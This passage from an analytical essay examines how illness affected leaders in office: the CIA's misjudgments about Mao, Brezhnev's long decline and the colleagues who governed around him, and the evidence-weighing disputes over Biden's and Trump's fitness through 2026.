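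The mistake mattered most in 1966. Mao had disappeared from public view the previous November, and in March analysts wrote in the president's daily briefing that a stroke had probably incapacitated him. When purges of senior officials began, analysts reasoned that nobody would have dared to carry them out unless Mao's control had weakened. In December they were still describing him as "just a figurehead" in the Cultural Revolution, which he had started and was directing. Because they had already decided he was finished, they mistook the purges, the clearest evidence of his power, for a sign of weakness. An internal memorandum of January 1972 finally raised serious doubts about long-distance diagnosis, but the agency's own journal continued to cite Mao as a success for the method.

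Miller's tally of the illnesses reported between 1945 and 1976 includes seven strokes and three cases of Parkinson's disease, but no ALS. The agency's forecasts of when Mao would die improved once he really was dying. In June 1976 it expected him to die by the end of the year, and in a report dated August it expected him to live a few more months. Miller counts the second forecast as an error, but Mao died in September. Hua's rise took the agency by "total surprise", and it explained his selection as a compromise between the factions. By then it had good reason to think Mao was feeble, but that did not help it predict whom he would choose.

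### The Great Leap Forward

Mao made his worst decisions long before he had ALS, and none of his decisions in 1971–76 did harm on the scale of the Great Leap Forward or the Cultural Revolution. He launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, forcing peasants into giant communes and diverting farm labour to industry and irrigation in the hope of overtaking the rich countries within years. Van de Ven puts the excess deaths in the famine that followed at 30 to 60 million, though some historians' estimates start below 30 million. Van de Ven also estimates that the Cultural Revolution, which Mao started at 72, killed at least half a million people.

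Mao was 65 when the party's leaders met in the summer of 1959 at Lushan, a mountain resort. The CIA suspected, on thin evidence, that he had already had a stroke, but his conduct there can be explained without one. He had been trying to moderate the Great Leap for months. According to the official biography, he knew that 25 million people in fifteen provinces had no food. Then his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy, and Mao took it as a personal attack. He purged Peng and drove the campaign forward again. The biography itself attributes the worst of the disaster to that decision.

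Teiwes argues that after two decades in which nearly everything had gone his way, Mao could not accept that a political experiment of 1957 had failed through his own misjudgment. He blamed his more cautious colleagues and looked for a new triumph in the Great Leap. The section on hubris syndrome discusses whether power itself breeds such recklessness. The Great Leap shows how little Mao's colleagues could do about a bad decision even when he was well, saw them often and spoke clearly. They waited for him to change course, and he did not do so decisively until the autumn of 1960.

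## Leonid Brezhnev's decline, 1974–1982

Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Communist Party from October 1964, when he and his colleagues overthrew Nikita Khrushchev, until he died in office on 10 November 1982, aged 75. He never had Mao's standing. He governed with the other members of the Politburo, and Khrushchev's fall had taught them that they could remove a leader. From early 1975 they knew that Brezhnev was often unfit to work, but they kept him in office for almost eight more years.

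### What his secretaries wrote down

From April 1965 the secretaries in Brezhnev's outer office logged his arrivals, departures, visitors and telephone calls. Brezhnev also kept a diary. Dönninghaus and Savin (2021), in *A Riddle Wrapped in a Mystery*, used both to reconstruct when and how much he worked.

Brezhnev worked long hours in his first ten years in power despite poor health, although some biographers describe him as a healthy man who disliked work. The logs show that in 1965 he usually reached the office at 8:30 in the morning and left at about eleven at night, and that until the end of 1974 he worked twelve hours or more on most days. He had probably had a heart attack in 1952. In August 1968, during a meeting in the crisis over Czechoslovakia, his speech became slurred and he had to lie down on the table. Doctors diagnosed a hypertensive crisis, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

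After 1974 the entries change:

| Date | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Usual working day from 8:30 a.m. to about 11 p.m. |
| October–November 1972 | 46 days in hospital, including six with no calls, visitors or mail |
| February 1975 | Seven visits to his offices in the whole month |
| August 1975 | Three weeks in Crimea; only one Politburo member reached him by telephone, once |
| March–April 1976 | Nearly two months in a sanatorium, with no outgoing calls on at least 13 days |
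| January 1977 | Three days to return a call from the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin |

The logs measure activity, and they might look the same for a depressed or heavily sedated man as for a man with dementia. The secretaries also wrote much less about Brezhnev's day after his illness, so some of the apparent decline may reflect thinner notes. But he also gave up things he had always done. In April 1975, for the first time, he cancelled his usual reception for regional party leaders after a Central Committee meeting. He had cultivated these men for years, and his power partly depended on them.

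Brezhnev's condition fluctuated. Anatoly Chernyaev, an official in the Central Committee's International Department, found him brisk and clear at a meeting on 24 May 1977, but wrote on 1 June that Brezhnev could only read out text in large letters. Honours seemed to revive him. After he became a marshal in May 1976, he gave speeches, received regional leaders and dealt with routine papers again, and the Order of Victory had a similar effect in February 1978.

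### Diseased arteries and sleeping pills

Brezhnev had atherosclerosis, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. The Moscow Times' *Before Putin, a String of Unhealthy Russian Leaders* attributes his speech problems to atherosclerosis of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. Disease of the aorta would not by itself slur speech, but narrowed arteries supplying the brain could. A jaw disease also impaired his speech. Chernyaev wrote in his diary, *Soviet Policy 1972–1991*, at the start of 1976 that Brezhnev had the disease and became hard to understand after 25 to 30 minutes of talking. According to *U.S. has list of Brezhnev ills*, a 1978 press report, American intelligence had heard that it was cancer, which was apparently wrong. The slurring is weak evidence about his mind, though millions of television viewers took it for senility.

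Brezhnev's sleeping pills probably impaired him more than his jaw did. He slept badly and seems to have begun taking sedatives in the 1960s. His doctors found that the stronger ones left him depressed and lethargic. By the late 1970s he was noting deliveries of tablets in his diary, some of them from colleagues. In May 1979 a deputy of Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, brought him medicine. In January 1982 Brezhnev wrote that he had received "yellow ones" from Andropov himself, who had a say in whether Brezhnev stayed in office. The entries don't identify the drug or the dose, so they cannot show how impaired he was on a particular day.

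Sedation and depression probably explain many of the swings in Brezhnev's condition, because both can disappear for a week and then return, which lasting damage from strokes would not normally do. Vascular disease made each recovery less complete.

### The attack on the train

In November 1974 Brezhnev met President Gerald Ford near Vladivostok and agreed the outline of a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Yevgeny Chazov, the cardiologist who ran the medical service for Soviet leaders, wrote in his 1992 memoir, which Dönninghaus and Savin quote, that Brezhnev was tense and bad-tempered on the way to the summit. According to Chazov, Brezhnev had a severe breakdown on a train towards Mongolia after seeing the Americans off. His bodyguard, Vladimir Medvedev, remembered a disturbance of the blood supply to the brain that left Brezhnev incoherent. The doctors revived him, and he went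 on to Mongolia and, in December, to France, where he twice tried to postpone talks because he was tired.

The attack came after the agreement with Ford, so it cannot have affected the terms. But Chazov also wrote that Brezhnev had been losing his quickness and capacity for analysis since the first half of 1974. No test results support this, and the logs show that he worked long hours in those months.

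Brezhnev entered hospital on 26 December 1974. In a memorandum of 15 January, *Brezhnev's Position* (1975), the CIA judged that this was not an emergency. It suspected that he had found illness a convenient excuse to cancel an unpromising visit to Cairo, and it passed on a report that he was already back at work. Its best guess was that he would resume "vigorous leadership". In fact he spent most of six weeks in hospital, so the agency had underestimated his illness, after years of overestimating Mao's.

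Brezhnev's colleagues were better informed. On 17 February 1975 the Politburo held an emergency session on his working routine. According to the minutes, the members agreed unanimously that he must stop overworking, to preserve his health "in the interests of the party and the country". They recorded a decision to reduce his workload and left him in his post.

### The "clinical death" of 1976

Roy Medvedev, a historian unrelated to the bodyguard, gave a much more dramatic account. The party had expelled him under Brezhnev for writing about Stalin. In 1988 he wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Brezhnev had suffered "clinical death" at the start of 1976, meaning that his heart and breathing had stopped before doctors revived him. The *Deseret News* quotes him as writing that Brezhnev could not work for the next three months because his speech and thinking were impaired. Roy Medvedev's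 *Political Portraits* (2015), which reprints his biography of Brezhnev, gives the period as two months. He gives no source for the episode.

The story that Brezhnev's thinking and speech failed for two or three months from January 1976 does not fit what he did that winter. On 26 December 1975 he was arguing about arms control with his aides. He negotiated with Henry Kissinger in Moscow from 21 to 23 January 1976, and delivered the main report at the party congress that opened on 24 February. He disappeared from public view only after an appearance on 7 March, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Brezhnev not at Czech congress*, a 12 April report from Moscow.

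Roy Medvedev may have linked a rumour of Brezhnev's clinical death to a real absence. Dönninghaus and Savin confirm that Brezhnev spent nearly two months in a sanatorium after the congress, following what they call a nervous breakdown, but they treat the clinical death as one of several myths that spread after his collapse in late 1974. Chernyaev noted rumours about Brezhnev's illness and possible successors in February 1975.

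Roy Medvedev's account of Brezhnev's actual death is doubtful too. He writes that Brezhnev left the breakfast table and that his wife found him on the carpet in his study. But Puchenkov (2023), who interviewed several members of the household, states in *Political Portrait of Brezhnev* that Brezhnev's bodyguard, Vladimir Medvedev, was the first to find him dead.

Chazov's testimony is better supported than Roy Medvedev's. Chazov treated Brezhnev, the bodyguard separately remembered the attack on the train, and Brezhnev's working life changed abruptly within weeks of it. But Chazov had reason to stress Brezhnev's misuse of pills, because Brezhnev declined for eight years under his care. Medvedev wrote at a distance, and the Los Angeles Times' *Brezhnev Seen as a Puppet in Last Years* described his article as apparently part of a campaign by the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, against opponents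 of reform. Medvedev's claim that Brezhnev had "ceased to understand what was happening" for six years is too sweeping.

### A fortnight at the hunting lodge

Chernyaev's diary gives the best view of how Brezhnev reasoned in this period. On 20 November 1975, Chernyaev wrote that Brezhnev seemed almost incapable of working. A month later, Chernyaev was staying with him at Zavidovo, a hunting estate outside Moscow, to help draft the report for the congress. His entries from there show Brezhnev as opinionated, sentimental and able to argue.

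Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, had persuaded Brezhnev to excuse him from an official visit to Japan. Brezhnev mentioned this at breakfast. His foreign policy aide, Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, told him he was wrong, because Moscow had promised the visit four times and the Japanese had already announced it. Brezhnev complained that this was a fine birthday present and walked out. An hour later he came back, admitted that the aide had won, and said he had told Gromyko to go.

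Brezhnev changed his mind again over a NATO offer to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads from Europe if the Soviet Union withdrew 1,000 tanks. He first saw little military risk in it, then ordered a refusal because he did not want to look frightened. Aleksandrov-Agentov argued that the Soviet Union had 16,000 tanks on its allies' territory and would lose nothing by withdrawing some. Brezhnev left the room, spent about 40 minutes on the telephone and told the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, to prepare a reply.

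In both cases Brezhnev followed an argument he disliked and gave way to it, which someone with severe dementia could hardly have done. But he had also given way to Gromyko, and his decisions seem to have depended heavily on who had last spoken to him. He told his aides that Grechko had asked for a military budget of 156 billion roubles instead of 140 billion, and had threatened to disclaim responsibility for the country's defence if he did not get it. "So I give," Brezhnev said, "and again, and again." He understood the cost and agreed anyway, which could be a sign of fatigue, though he had always preferred to keep the army's leaders content.

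### Who decided instead

From 1975 Brezhnev gradually handed foreign policy to Gromyko, Andropov and Dmitry Ustinov, who succeeded Grechko as defence minister in 1976. Aleksandrov-Agentov called them the "troika". Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, supervised domestic affairs with several others. Politburo commissions worked out decisions in advance, and the full Politburo approved them in meetings that shrank from several hours to as little as 45 minutes. Brezhnev kept personal control only of senior appointments.

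Konstantin Chernenko had worked for Brezhnev since the early 1950s and ran the department that handled the leadership's papers. He prepared documents for Brezhnev to sign and controlled who could speak to him, much as Mao's secretary and nephew did in Beijing. By late 1975 even Politburo members had to go through Chernenko. He had no major department or army of his own, and he owed his importance to seeing Brezhnev every day.

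*The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev 1980* shows how this group could speak for Brezhnev. In January 1980 *Pravda* published Brezhnev's answers to questions about Afghanistan. Gromyko and Boris Ponomarev, the head of the International Department, had proposed the interview. A deputy foreign minister wrote the answers, but a commission that included Suslov, Andropov and Gromyko rejected them as too soft. Another official wrote a harder version, the commission signed it, and Suslov ordered it sent to Chernenko, who was by then almost the only person seeing Brezhnev. Leaders commonly use speechwriters, but here Brezhnev's colleagues also settled the content before the text went to him.

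Brezhnev contributed little to the December 1979 invasion of Afghanistan beyond his consent. Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko prepared it, and he approved it on 12 December. According to Dönninghaus and Savin, he regularly hunted at Zavidovo and attended hockey matches in Moscow during the first three weeks of that month. Puchenkov considers the invasion the gravest mistake of Brezhnev's rule, but colleagues in better health had recommended it.

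Puchenkov also argues that Brezhnev could still judge well, because he firmly opposed invading Poland, where the Solidarity trade union was challenging the communist government. That is a fair argument, but by December 1981 Andropov and Suslov also opposed an invasion. Neither decision shows how Brezhnev's illness affected his judgment, because in both he agreed with the men around him.

In domestic policy, the more common problem was that nobody made decisions. In September 1975 Chernyaev complained that everything of substance needed Brezhnev's approval, so work stopped while Brezhnev was away. The troika could act because its members ran the foreign ministry, the KGB and the armed forces and agreed with one another. Nobody had comparable authority over the economy. Kosygin, who headed the government, was Brezhnev's old rival, and some of his calls never reached Brezhnev. In November 1979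 Brezhnev went hunting after a Central Committee meeting without seeing any of the regional secretaries who had asked for an appointment.

Brezhnev kept an interest in some tasks, such as collecting crop figures, which was easier than deciding why Soviet farms produced so little. He had always telephoned regional party offices himself to ask about rain and the state of the crops, but in the spring of 1981 he had his secretaries do it. On 3 June one of them rang 15 cities, and on Sunday 7 June Brezhnev called in personally for the latest figures.

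Illness only partly explains this drift. The leadership had let Kosygin's 1965 economic reform fade by about 1970, when Brezhnev was still working twelve-hour days. The historian Dmitri Volkogonov, whom Puchenkov quotes, thought Brezhnev wanted to achieve everything while changing nothing. A healthy Brezhnev would probably have avoided reform too. His illness made it harder for anyone else to begin reforms, because proposals needed his approval and few people could see him.

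### Why his colleagues kept him

The party had no procedure for retiring a General Secretary. The post had no fixed term or age limit, and Lenin and Stalin had died in power. The Central Committee could formally replace a General Secretary at any meeting, but someone had to propose it, and if the proposal failed, that person's career was over. Brezhnev had already removed several rivals by sending them to minor posts or into retirement.

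Brezhnev reportedly offered to step down in 1979. Puchenkov finds that he asked to retire more than once, that his wife urged him to go, and that the Politburo would not let him. The evidence comes from interviews with Brezhnev's photographer, the commandant of his country house, and his bodyguard Vladimir Medvedev. All three were fond of him and told Puchenkov that his mind worked to the last day, so they may have wanted to spare him the blame for staying too long. But the requests are plausible, because the CIA had guessed in January 1975 that he might retire "rather willingly" to protect his reputation.

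Politburo members had two reasons to refuse the offer, according to Puchenkov. They expected to lose their own posts if Brezhnev left, and they suspected that the offer might be a trap to find out who wanted him gone. The suspicion was reasonable, since Brezhnev joked in 1978, while decorating the world chess champion Anatoly Karpov, that a man who had taken the crown should hold on to it and give it to nobody. As for their posts, Andropov told Gorbachev, newly arrived in Moscow, that what mattered most was "Leonid Ilyich and his support". Roy Medvedev wrote, more harshly, that corrupt officials needed Brezhnev to appear in public because they were safe while he ruled.

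Brezhnev's colleagues also had no agreed successor. He favoured both Chernenko and Andropov, and in his last months also mentioned the Ukrainian party leader, Volodymyr Shcherbytsky. Each contender could accept a weak Brezhnev more easily than a strong rival. Brezhnev's recoveries also helped keep him in office, because a colleague who thought of raising the question of his leadership in a bad month might find him chairing meetings again in the next.

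Keeping the ailing Brezhnev in public view exposed him to ridicule. In a January 1977 entry in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1977*, Chernyaev doubted that anyone in the country could watch the endless award ceremonies for Brezhnev's seventieth birthday without mockery. When Brezhnev addressed a congress in Prague in 1981, Time's *Ailing but Determined* reported that an ambulance followed his limousine and his delivery was halting and distorted. His doctors helped keep up appearances. Chazov wrote, in a passage The Moscow Times quotes, that it was becoming "harder and harder" for them to make him look active and intelligent.

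In March 1982 a walkway collapsed on Brezhnev's party at an aircraft factory in Tashkent and injured him badly. *Soviet puzzle deepens*, a press report from that April, gives the official explanation for his absence as a "routine winter holiday". Nagorski, then a *Newsweek* correspondent in Moscow, writes in *Brezhnev's Final Days* that American intelligence reportedly concluded Brezhnev had suffered a "very serious" stroke, would probably die, and would resign in May if he survived. Brezhnev survived the spring and stayed in office. On 7 November he stood for hours in the cold to review the annual parade. Two days later he worked in the Kremlin and received Andropov. He died of cardiac arrest the next morning.

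### Andropov and Chernenko

The commandant of the house told Puchenkov that Ustinov, Gromyko and Andropov settled the succession beside Brezhnev's body, and that Ustinov told Andropov to take over. The Central Committee confirmed the choice two days later. Andropov was 68 and had long had kidney disease. In February 1983 his kidneys failed and he began dialysis. He made his last public appearance that August, and from the autumn he lived in a hospital on the edge of Moscow.

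These were among the most dangerous months of the Cold War. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Later that month American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on these weapons. Andropov missed the November parade, which officials attributed to a cold, and the government continued to issue statements in his name.

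Kidney failure can cloud the mind when waste products build up in the blood, but colleagues who visited Andropov described him as physically wasted and mentally clear. His suspicion of Washington can also be explained without illness, since in 1981, as head of the KGB, he had already ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. His confinement mattered more because it limited his ability to check information. He depended on papers and a few visitors at a time when a false alarm might have required him to question several people quickly.

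Andropov also lost some control over what was issued in his name. His aide Arkady Volsky later said that in December 1983 Andropov added a passage to his speech for a Central Committee meeting he was too ill to attend, asking that Gorbachev chair the Politburo in his absence. Volsky said the passage was missing from the text members received. The story rests largely on his word, but if it is true, Andropov's colleagues overruled him by removing the passage.

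Andropov died on 9 February 1984. Four days later the Central Committee chose Chernenko, who was 72 and had emphysema, a lung disease. Brezhnev had become seriously ill only after years in power, and Andropov's colleagues could have hoped that he would last. They had no such excuse with Chernenko, who was obviously short of breath when he spoke. He had controlled access to Brezhnev, and he suited elderly men who wanted to keep their posts and put off a decision about Gorbachev. He was ill for much of his thirteen months in office and died on 10 March 1985. The Politburo turned to Gorbachev, who was 54, only after three leaders had died in 28 months.

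## The disputes over Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's fitness for office

Americans still disagree about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump was fit to be president, although they have watched both men speak live for hours and read summaries of their medical examinations. Soviet citizens had to judge Brezhnev's health from rumour and a few televised ceremonies. Biden took office in January 2021 at 78 and left at 82. Trump was 78 when he returned to office in January 2025 and turned 80 in June 2026. Neither man's doctors have announced a diagnosis of a cognitive disorder.

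### The special counsel's report and the debate

Robert Hur, a special counsel, investigated classified papers found at Biden's home and former office. He interviewed Biden for about five hours on 8 and 9 October 2023. In a report released in February 2024, he recommended no charges, partly because he expected a jury to see Biden as a sympathetic elderly man "with a poor memory". He wrote that Biden could not remember when his vice presidency had ended or, even within several years, when his son Beau had died. On the evening of the report's release, Biden told reporters that his memory was fine. During the same appearance, he mistakenly called the president of Egypt the president of Mexico.

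Hur was a lawyer predicting how jurors would react, and he gave Biden no medical test. The transcript shows that Biden remembered the day and month of his son's death but was unsure of the year. The interview began the day after Hamas attacked Israel, when Biden was busy with the crisis and probably tired. No one has connected his lapses with anything he decided about Israel that week.

Biden's physician, Kevin O'Connor, declared him fit for duty three weeks after Hur's report came out. O'Connor described a detailed neurological examination that found no sign of a stroke or Parkinson's disease, but he did not give Biden a cognitive test. The White House press secretary said Biden passed a cognitive test every day by doing his job.

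In a televised debate with Trump on 27 June 2024, Biden spoke in a weak voice and lost his train of thought in several answers, which he blamed on a cold and jet lag. Two weeks later, at a NATO summit in Washington, he introduced the president of Ukraine as "President Putin", then answered reporters' questions on foreign policy for almost an hour. Mixing up names is weak evidence about judgment, and answering questions well for an hour is only somewhat better. Biden gave up his candidacy on 21 July but remained president for another six months. According to Jacobson and Sherman (2026) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, some Republicans called for his removal under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment after the Hur report and again after the debate.

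### What Biden's aides later described

In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Biden's staff had limited his contact with others since the start of his term. Staff asked visitors to keep meetings short, and senior advisers often dealt with cabinet members in his place. He held nine full cabinet meetings in four years, compared with 25 in Trump's first term. One former aide remembered an official postponing a meeting in 2021 because Biden was having a bad day. The journalists Jake Tapper and Alex Thompson gave a similar account in *Original Sin* (2025), in which a small group of advisers and relatives hid his condition from the public and most of his party.

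These accounts agree, but most of the sources spoke anonymously, and many spoke only after the Democrats had lost the election. Some had reason to blame the defeat on Biden or to explain their earlier silence. A spokesman for Biden responded that the book did not show that Biden had failed to do his job or that national security had suffered.

### The autopen inquiry

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature. In 2005 the Justice Department advised that a president may direct an aide to sign a bill with one. The president must make the decision personally, so the dispute about Biden is whether he approved the documents his staff signed this way.

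The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published its report on 28 October 2025. According to the announcement from the office of Rep. James Comer, the committee's chairman, *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), aides exercised presidential authority and took executive actions without Biden's direct authorisation. Comer referred the matter to the Justice Department and to the medical board that licenses doctors in Washington. The House Oversight Committee (2025) adds that some of Biden's staff did not know who was authorising signatures in his name, and that others invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to testify against themselves. O'Connor was among those who refused to answer, and his lawyers also cited patient confidentiality.

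The House Republicans' report on the Biden autopen mostly repeated public information, according to an Associated Press story printed in Hutch Post's *Read the report* (2025). It contained no concrete evidence that aides had conspired to enact policies without Biden's knowledge, or that he was unaware of laws, pardons or orders signed in his name. Biden called such claims "ridiculous and false", according to PBS's *House Republicans unveil Biden autopen report but offer little new information*.

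Biden told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that he had made every clemency decision himself, but he and his aides confirmed that he had not approved each name in the largest groups. He had chosen the criteria, and his staff worked out which prisoners met them. Presidents routinely delegate in this way, and the decision is still the president's if he understood the criteria and meant them to apply. The committee found poor record-keeping, which makes it hard for Biden to prove that he approved a particular document but does not prove that he didn't.

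Trump has treated the matter as settled, announcing in November 2025 that he was terminating the actions Biden had signed by autopen. The House Oversight Committee welcomed the announcement in *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Termination of Biden Executive Actions*. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders for any reason, so Trump did not need a finding about Biden's mental state to withdraw them. The Constitution gives presidents no power to revoke a predecessor's pardons.

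### Whether Biden's decline affected a crisis

The committee's report claims that the concealment of Biden's condition put national security at risk, and that the harm "will likely never be fully calculated". The closest thing to an example is the *Journal*'s report that Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was worried about the planned withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 and could not reach Biden by phone. The withdrawal ended in chaos at Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans.

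The decision to leave Afghanistan was consistent with Biden's earlier views. He had argued against sending more troops there as vice president in 2009, and Trump had signed an agreement in 2020 to withdraw by May 2021. Biden did overrule healthy advisers, since his senior generals wanted to keep about 2,500 soldiers in the country, but he had heard their case and had rejected similar advice twelve years before. Restricted access to Biden may have kept useful warnings about the evacuation from him, but nobody has shown that a call from Smith would have changed the plan.

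No published account has shown that Biden's decline made a decision worse in a crisis. His age much more clearly hurt his party's campaign. Because he ran again and then withdrew, his vice president, Kamala Harris, had only 107 days to campaign against Trump.

### Trump's medical reports

All the cognitive test results that Trump's doctors have published are perfect. According to ABC News' *Trump’s physician says the president is in 'excellent health'* (2026), he scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment in 2018, in 2025 and on 26 May 2026. After the latest examination, his physician, the navy captain Sean Barbabella, called his cognitive performance excellent and said he was "fully fit" to serve.

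The Montreal test takes about ten minutes. The patient draws a clock, names animals, repeats sentences and recalls five words after a delay, and doctors usually count a score of 26 or more as normal. A perfect score makes advanced dementia very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a subtle decline in someone who started from a high level or has taken the test several times. Gounder argues in *What Trump’s Physical Exam Doesn’t Test* that the test cannot assess fitness for duty, because being president depends on judgment and other abilities used in the work. Longer neuropsychological tests measure planning, restraint and speed separately, but neither Biden nor Trump has released such results.

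The other published findings concern Trump's body:

- **April 2025:** Barbabella (2025), in *President Donald J. Trump's Annual Physical Examination Results*, describes an examination at Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington, with 14 consulting specialists.
- **July 2025:** Trump's legs were swelling. Barbabella (2025), in *President Donald J. Trump's Health Status Update*, attributes this to chronic venous insufficiency, in which leg veins return blood poorly. The condition is common in older people and does not affect the mind.
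- **October 2025:** Trump went back to Walter Reed for what Barbabella (2025), in *President Donald J. Trump Completes Comprehensive Follow-Up Evaluation*, calls "advanced imaging". Trump said that he had had an MRI, and months later said that it was a CT scan.
- **May 2026:** Trump weighed 238 pounds, 14 more than a year earlier. The report blamed the bruises on his hands on handshaking and aspirin, and advised him to switch to a low dose.

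In a letter to Barbabella on 10 April, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, demanded a full neuropsychological assessment of Trump within two weeks and a briefing under oath (Raskin, 2026). The White House spokesman Davis Ingle replied that Raskin was "a stupid person's idea of a smart person", according to Axios' *Raskin demands Trump cognitive test in 25th Amendment push* (2026). Ingle also praised Trump's sharpness and energy and accused Democrats of having covered up for Biden.

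Raskin (2026) wrote again on 18 June to ask why the May examination had involved 22 specialists and a second heart scan about six months after the first. The White House had told the *Washington Post* that the size of the team reflected best practice and that some of the 22 were generalists, but it would not name the doctors' fields. Raskin's questions about disclosure are fair, but the size of the team and the repeat scan are poor evidence of cognitive decline. A cautious doctor might order many tests for a president of nearly 80, and a heart scan does not measure how well he reasons.

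*Trump's Round-the-Clock Medical Bubble Revealed* (Francis, 2026) reported in October that Barbabella or a colleague must always be within three minutes of Trump, and the same caution applies to this report. Doctors travel with every modern president. No law requires presidents to publish their medical records, and the newsletter writer St badhon (2026) reports in *Seven Months of Unanswered Letters About the President's Health* that the requests were still unanswered in mid-November. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

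### Changes in Trump's speech and working day

Reporters have compared Trump's recent conduct with his past conduct, which is more informative than listing individual slips. In October 2024 the *New York Times* published a computer analysis of his rally speeches. The speeches lasted 82 minutes on average, up from 45 in 2016, and he used absolute words such as "always" and "never" 13% more often. In November 2025 the newspaper counted his official appearances since returning to office and found 39% fewer than in the same months of 2017. His public events also started later in the day.

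These comparisons are evidence of change, and ageing is an obvious explanation, but there are others. A candidate whose crowds will wait for him may talk for longer, and a president in his second term may prefer to work by telephone. The counts also leave out whatever Trump does in private. The case that Biden was declining rested partly on the same kind of evidence, a shorter and more protected day, so anyone who found that evidence persuasive about Biden should give it some weight for Trump too.

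Single lapses deserve less weight. In June 2024 Trump challenged Biden to take a cognitive test and, in the next sentence, called the doctor who had given him his own test, Ronny Jackson, "Ronny Johnson" (ABC News' *Trump challenges Biden to a cognitive test*). Fortune (2026) reports that Trump has closed his eyes for long stretches in meetings, though he denies having fallen asleep. Daytime sleepiness can have many causes, including going to bed late, and Trump often posts on social media in the middle of the night.

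### The physicians' statement of April 2026

On 30 April 2026, a group of 36 doctors and other mental health professionals declared Trump mentally unfit and called for his removal with "the greatest urgency". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island inserted the full text of their statement into the Congressional Record (2026) for himself and his fellow Democrat Jack Reed. Senators routinely add documents this way when no one objects, and the Senate did not vote on the statement's content.

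The signatories acknowledged that none of them had examined Trump and said that a formal diagnosis was not their role. They listed what they considered observable signs: rambling speech, factual confusion, sudden changes of strategy, apparent sleepiness, grandiose beliefs, poor impulse control, and 150 social media posts in one night. They concluded that he lacked the capacity to do the job. Jerome Kroll and Claire Pouncey, who had argued against the Goldwater Rule in 2016, both signed.

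The rambling and confusion on the list are possible symptoms, and a doctor could compare recordings from different years to see whether they have increased. The threats against opponents, claims of unlimited authority and images of Trump as pope are political conduct that a healthy politician might engage in deliberately. The statement says that Trump has deteriorated since 2024 but includes no measurements. Many of its signatories are psychiatrists, but others specialise in public health, emergency medicine or internal medicine, and several have long campaigned against nuclear weapons, which the statement discusses at length.

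Its history is also questionable. It presents the disputed story of Schlesinger's 1974 instruction as fact and adds a report that someone quietly removed the nuclear codes from Nixon's control.

Reddy (2026), in *Hate Trump all you want*, takes the opposing view that diagnosis from a distance is bad science and that Trump's fitness is a question for medical evidence. This is a sound objection to labelling him with a disease, but it does little to defend the White House, which holds the medical evidence and has declined to release most of it.

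### The threats against Iran

Calls to remove Trump under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment became common during the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. On Easter Sunday, 5 April, he published an obscene message threatening to bomb Iran's power plants and bridges unless it opened the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Two days later he wrote, "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again." He agreed to a two-week ceasefire later that day.

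At least 85 House Democrats favoured using the 25th Amendment to remove Trump, according to an Axios count cited on a page from Rep. John Larson's office. Some of Trump's former allies on the right agreed, including the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, who said that he had "gone insane". The broadcaster Tucker Carlson urged officials to keep the nuclear codes from him. Neither is loyal to the Democrats, but both had opposed attacking Iran since 2025, so they disliked Trump's policy as well as his language.

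Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, credited the threat with making Iran ask for a ceasefire and agree to reopen the strait (Groves, Mascaro and Freking, 2026, *Democrats grow bolder on talk about removing Trump from office*). The order of events fits her account but does not prove it, since Iran was already under heavy attack and both sides had other reasons to stop. By late June, Trump had signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran, while talks on a lasting peace continued (Quinnipiac University, 2026, *60% of Voters Think U.S. Military Action Against Iran Was Not Worth*).

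Trump has no documented cognitive illness that would explain his threats of April 2026, and they were not a clear break with his past. In 2017 he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and in May 2019 he wrote that a war would be "the official end of Iran". The language in 2026 was cruder and the threat larger, so a critic could argue that he had lost some restraint, but he had used extreme threats as a bargaining method for years.

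Healthy colleagues supported the war, including the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who called it a military victory. They may have been reluctant to contradict Trump, so their support is weaker evidence than Macmillan's arguments to Eden. The threats plainly came from Trump, and nobody has suggested that an aide was deciding for him. A person can consider the decisions reckless without attributing them to illness, and no source shows that illness changed them.

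Many of those who called for Trump's removal seem to have had misconduct in mind. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted him removed "by his Cabinet or Congress", and John Larson filed 13 articles of impeachment, which is a process for punishing offences. Michael Gerhardt, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told Jacobson and Sherman that the 25th Amendment covers only physical or mental inability, not misconduct.

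Invoking the 25th Amendment also depends on the people closest to the president. KEYT found no sign that Vice President JD Vance or any cabinet member was considering it. On 17 April, a Democrat asked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whether he would insist on an assessment of Trump's mental fitness, and Kennedy answered "Absolutely not" (Rep. Mark Takano's office's *RFK Jr. Refuses Mental Fitness Test for Trump* (2026)). Trump had joked about the amendment at a cabinet meeting on 26 March, saying that if he revealed his plans for Iran, they would probably use it on him, "which they didn't do with Biden, which is shocking".

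### Raskin's bill for a commission

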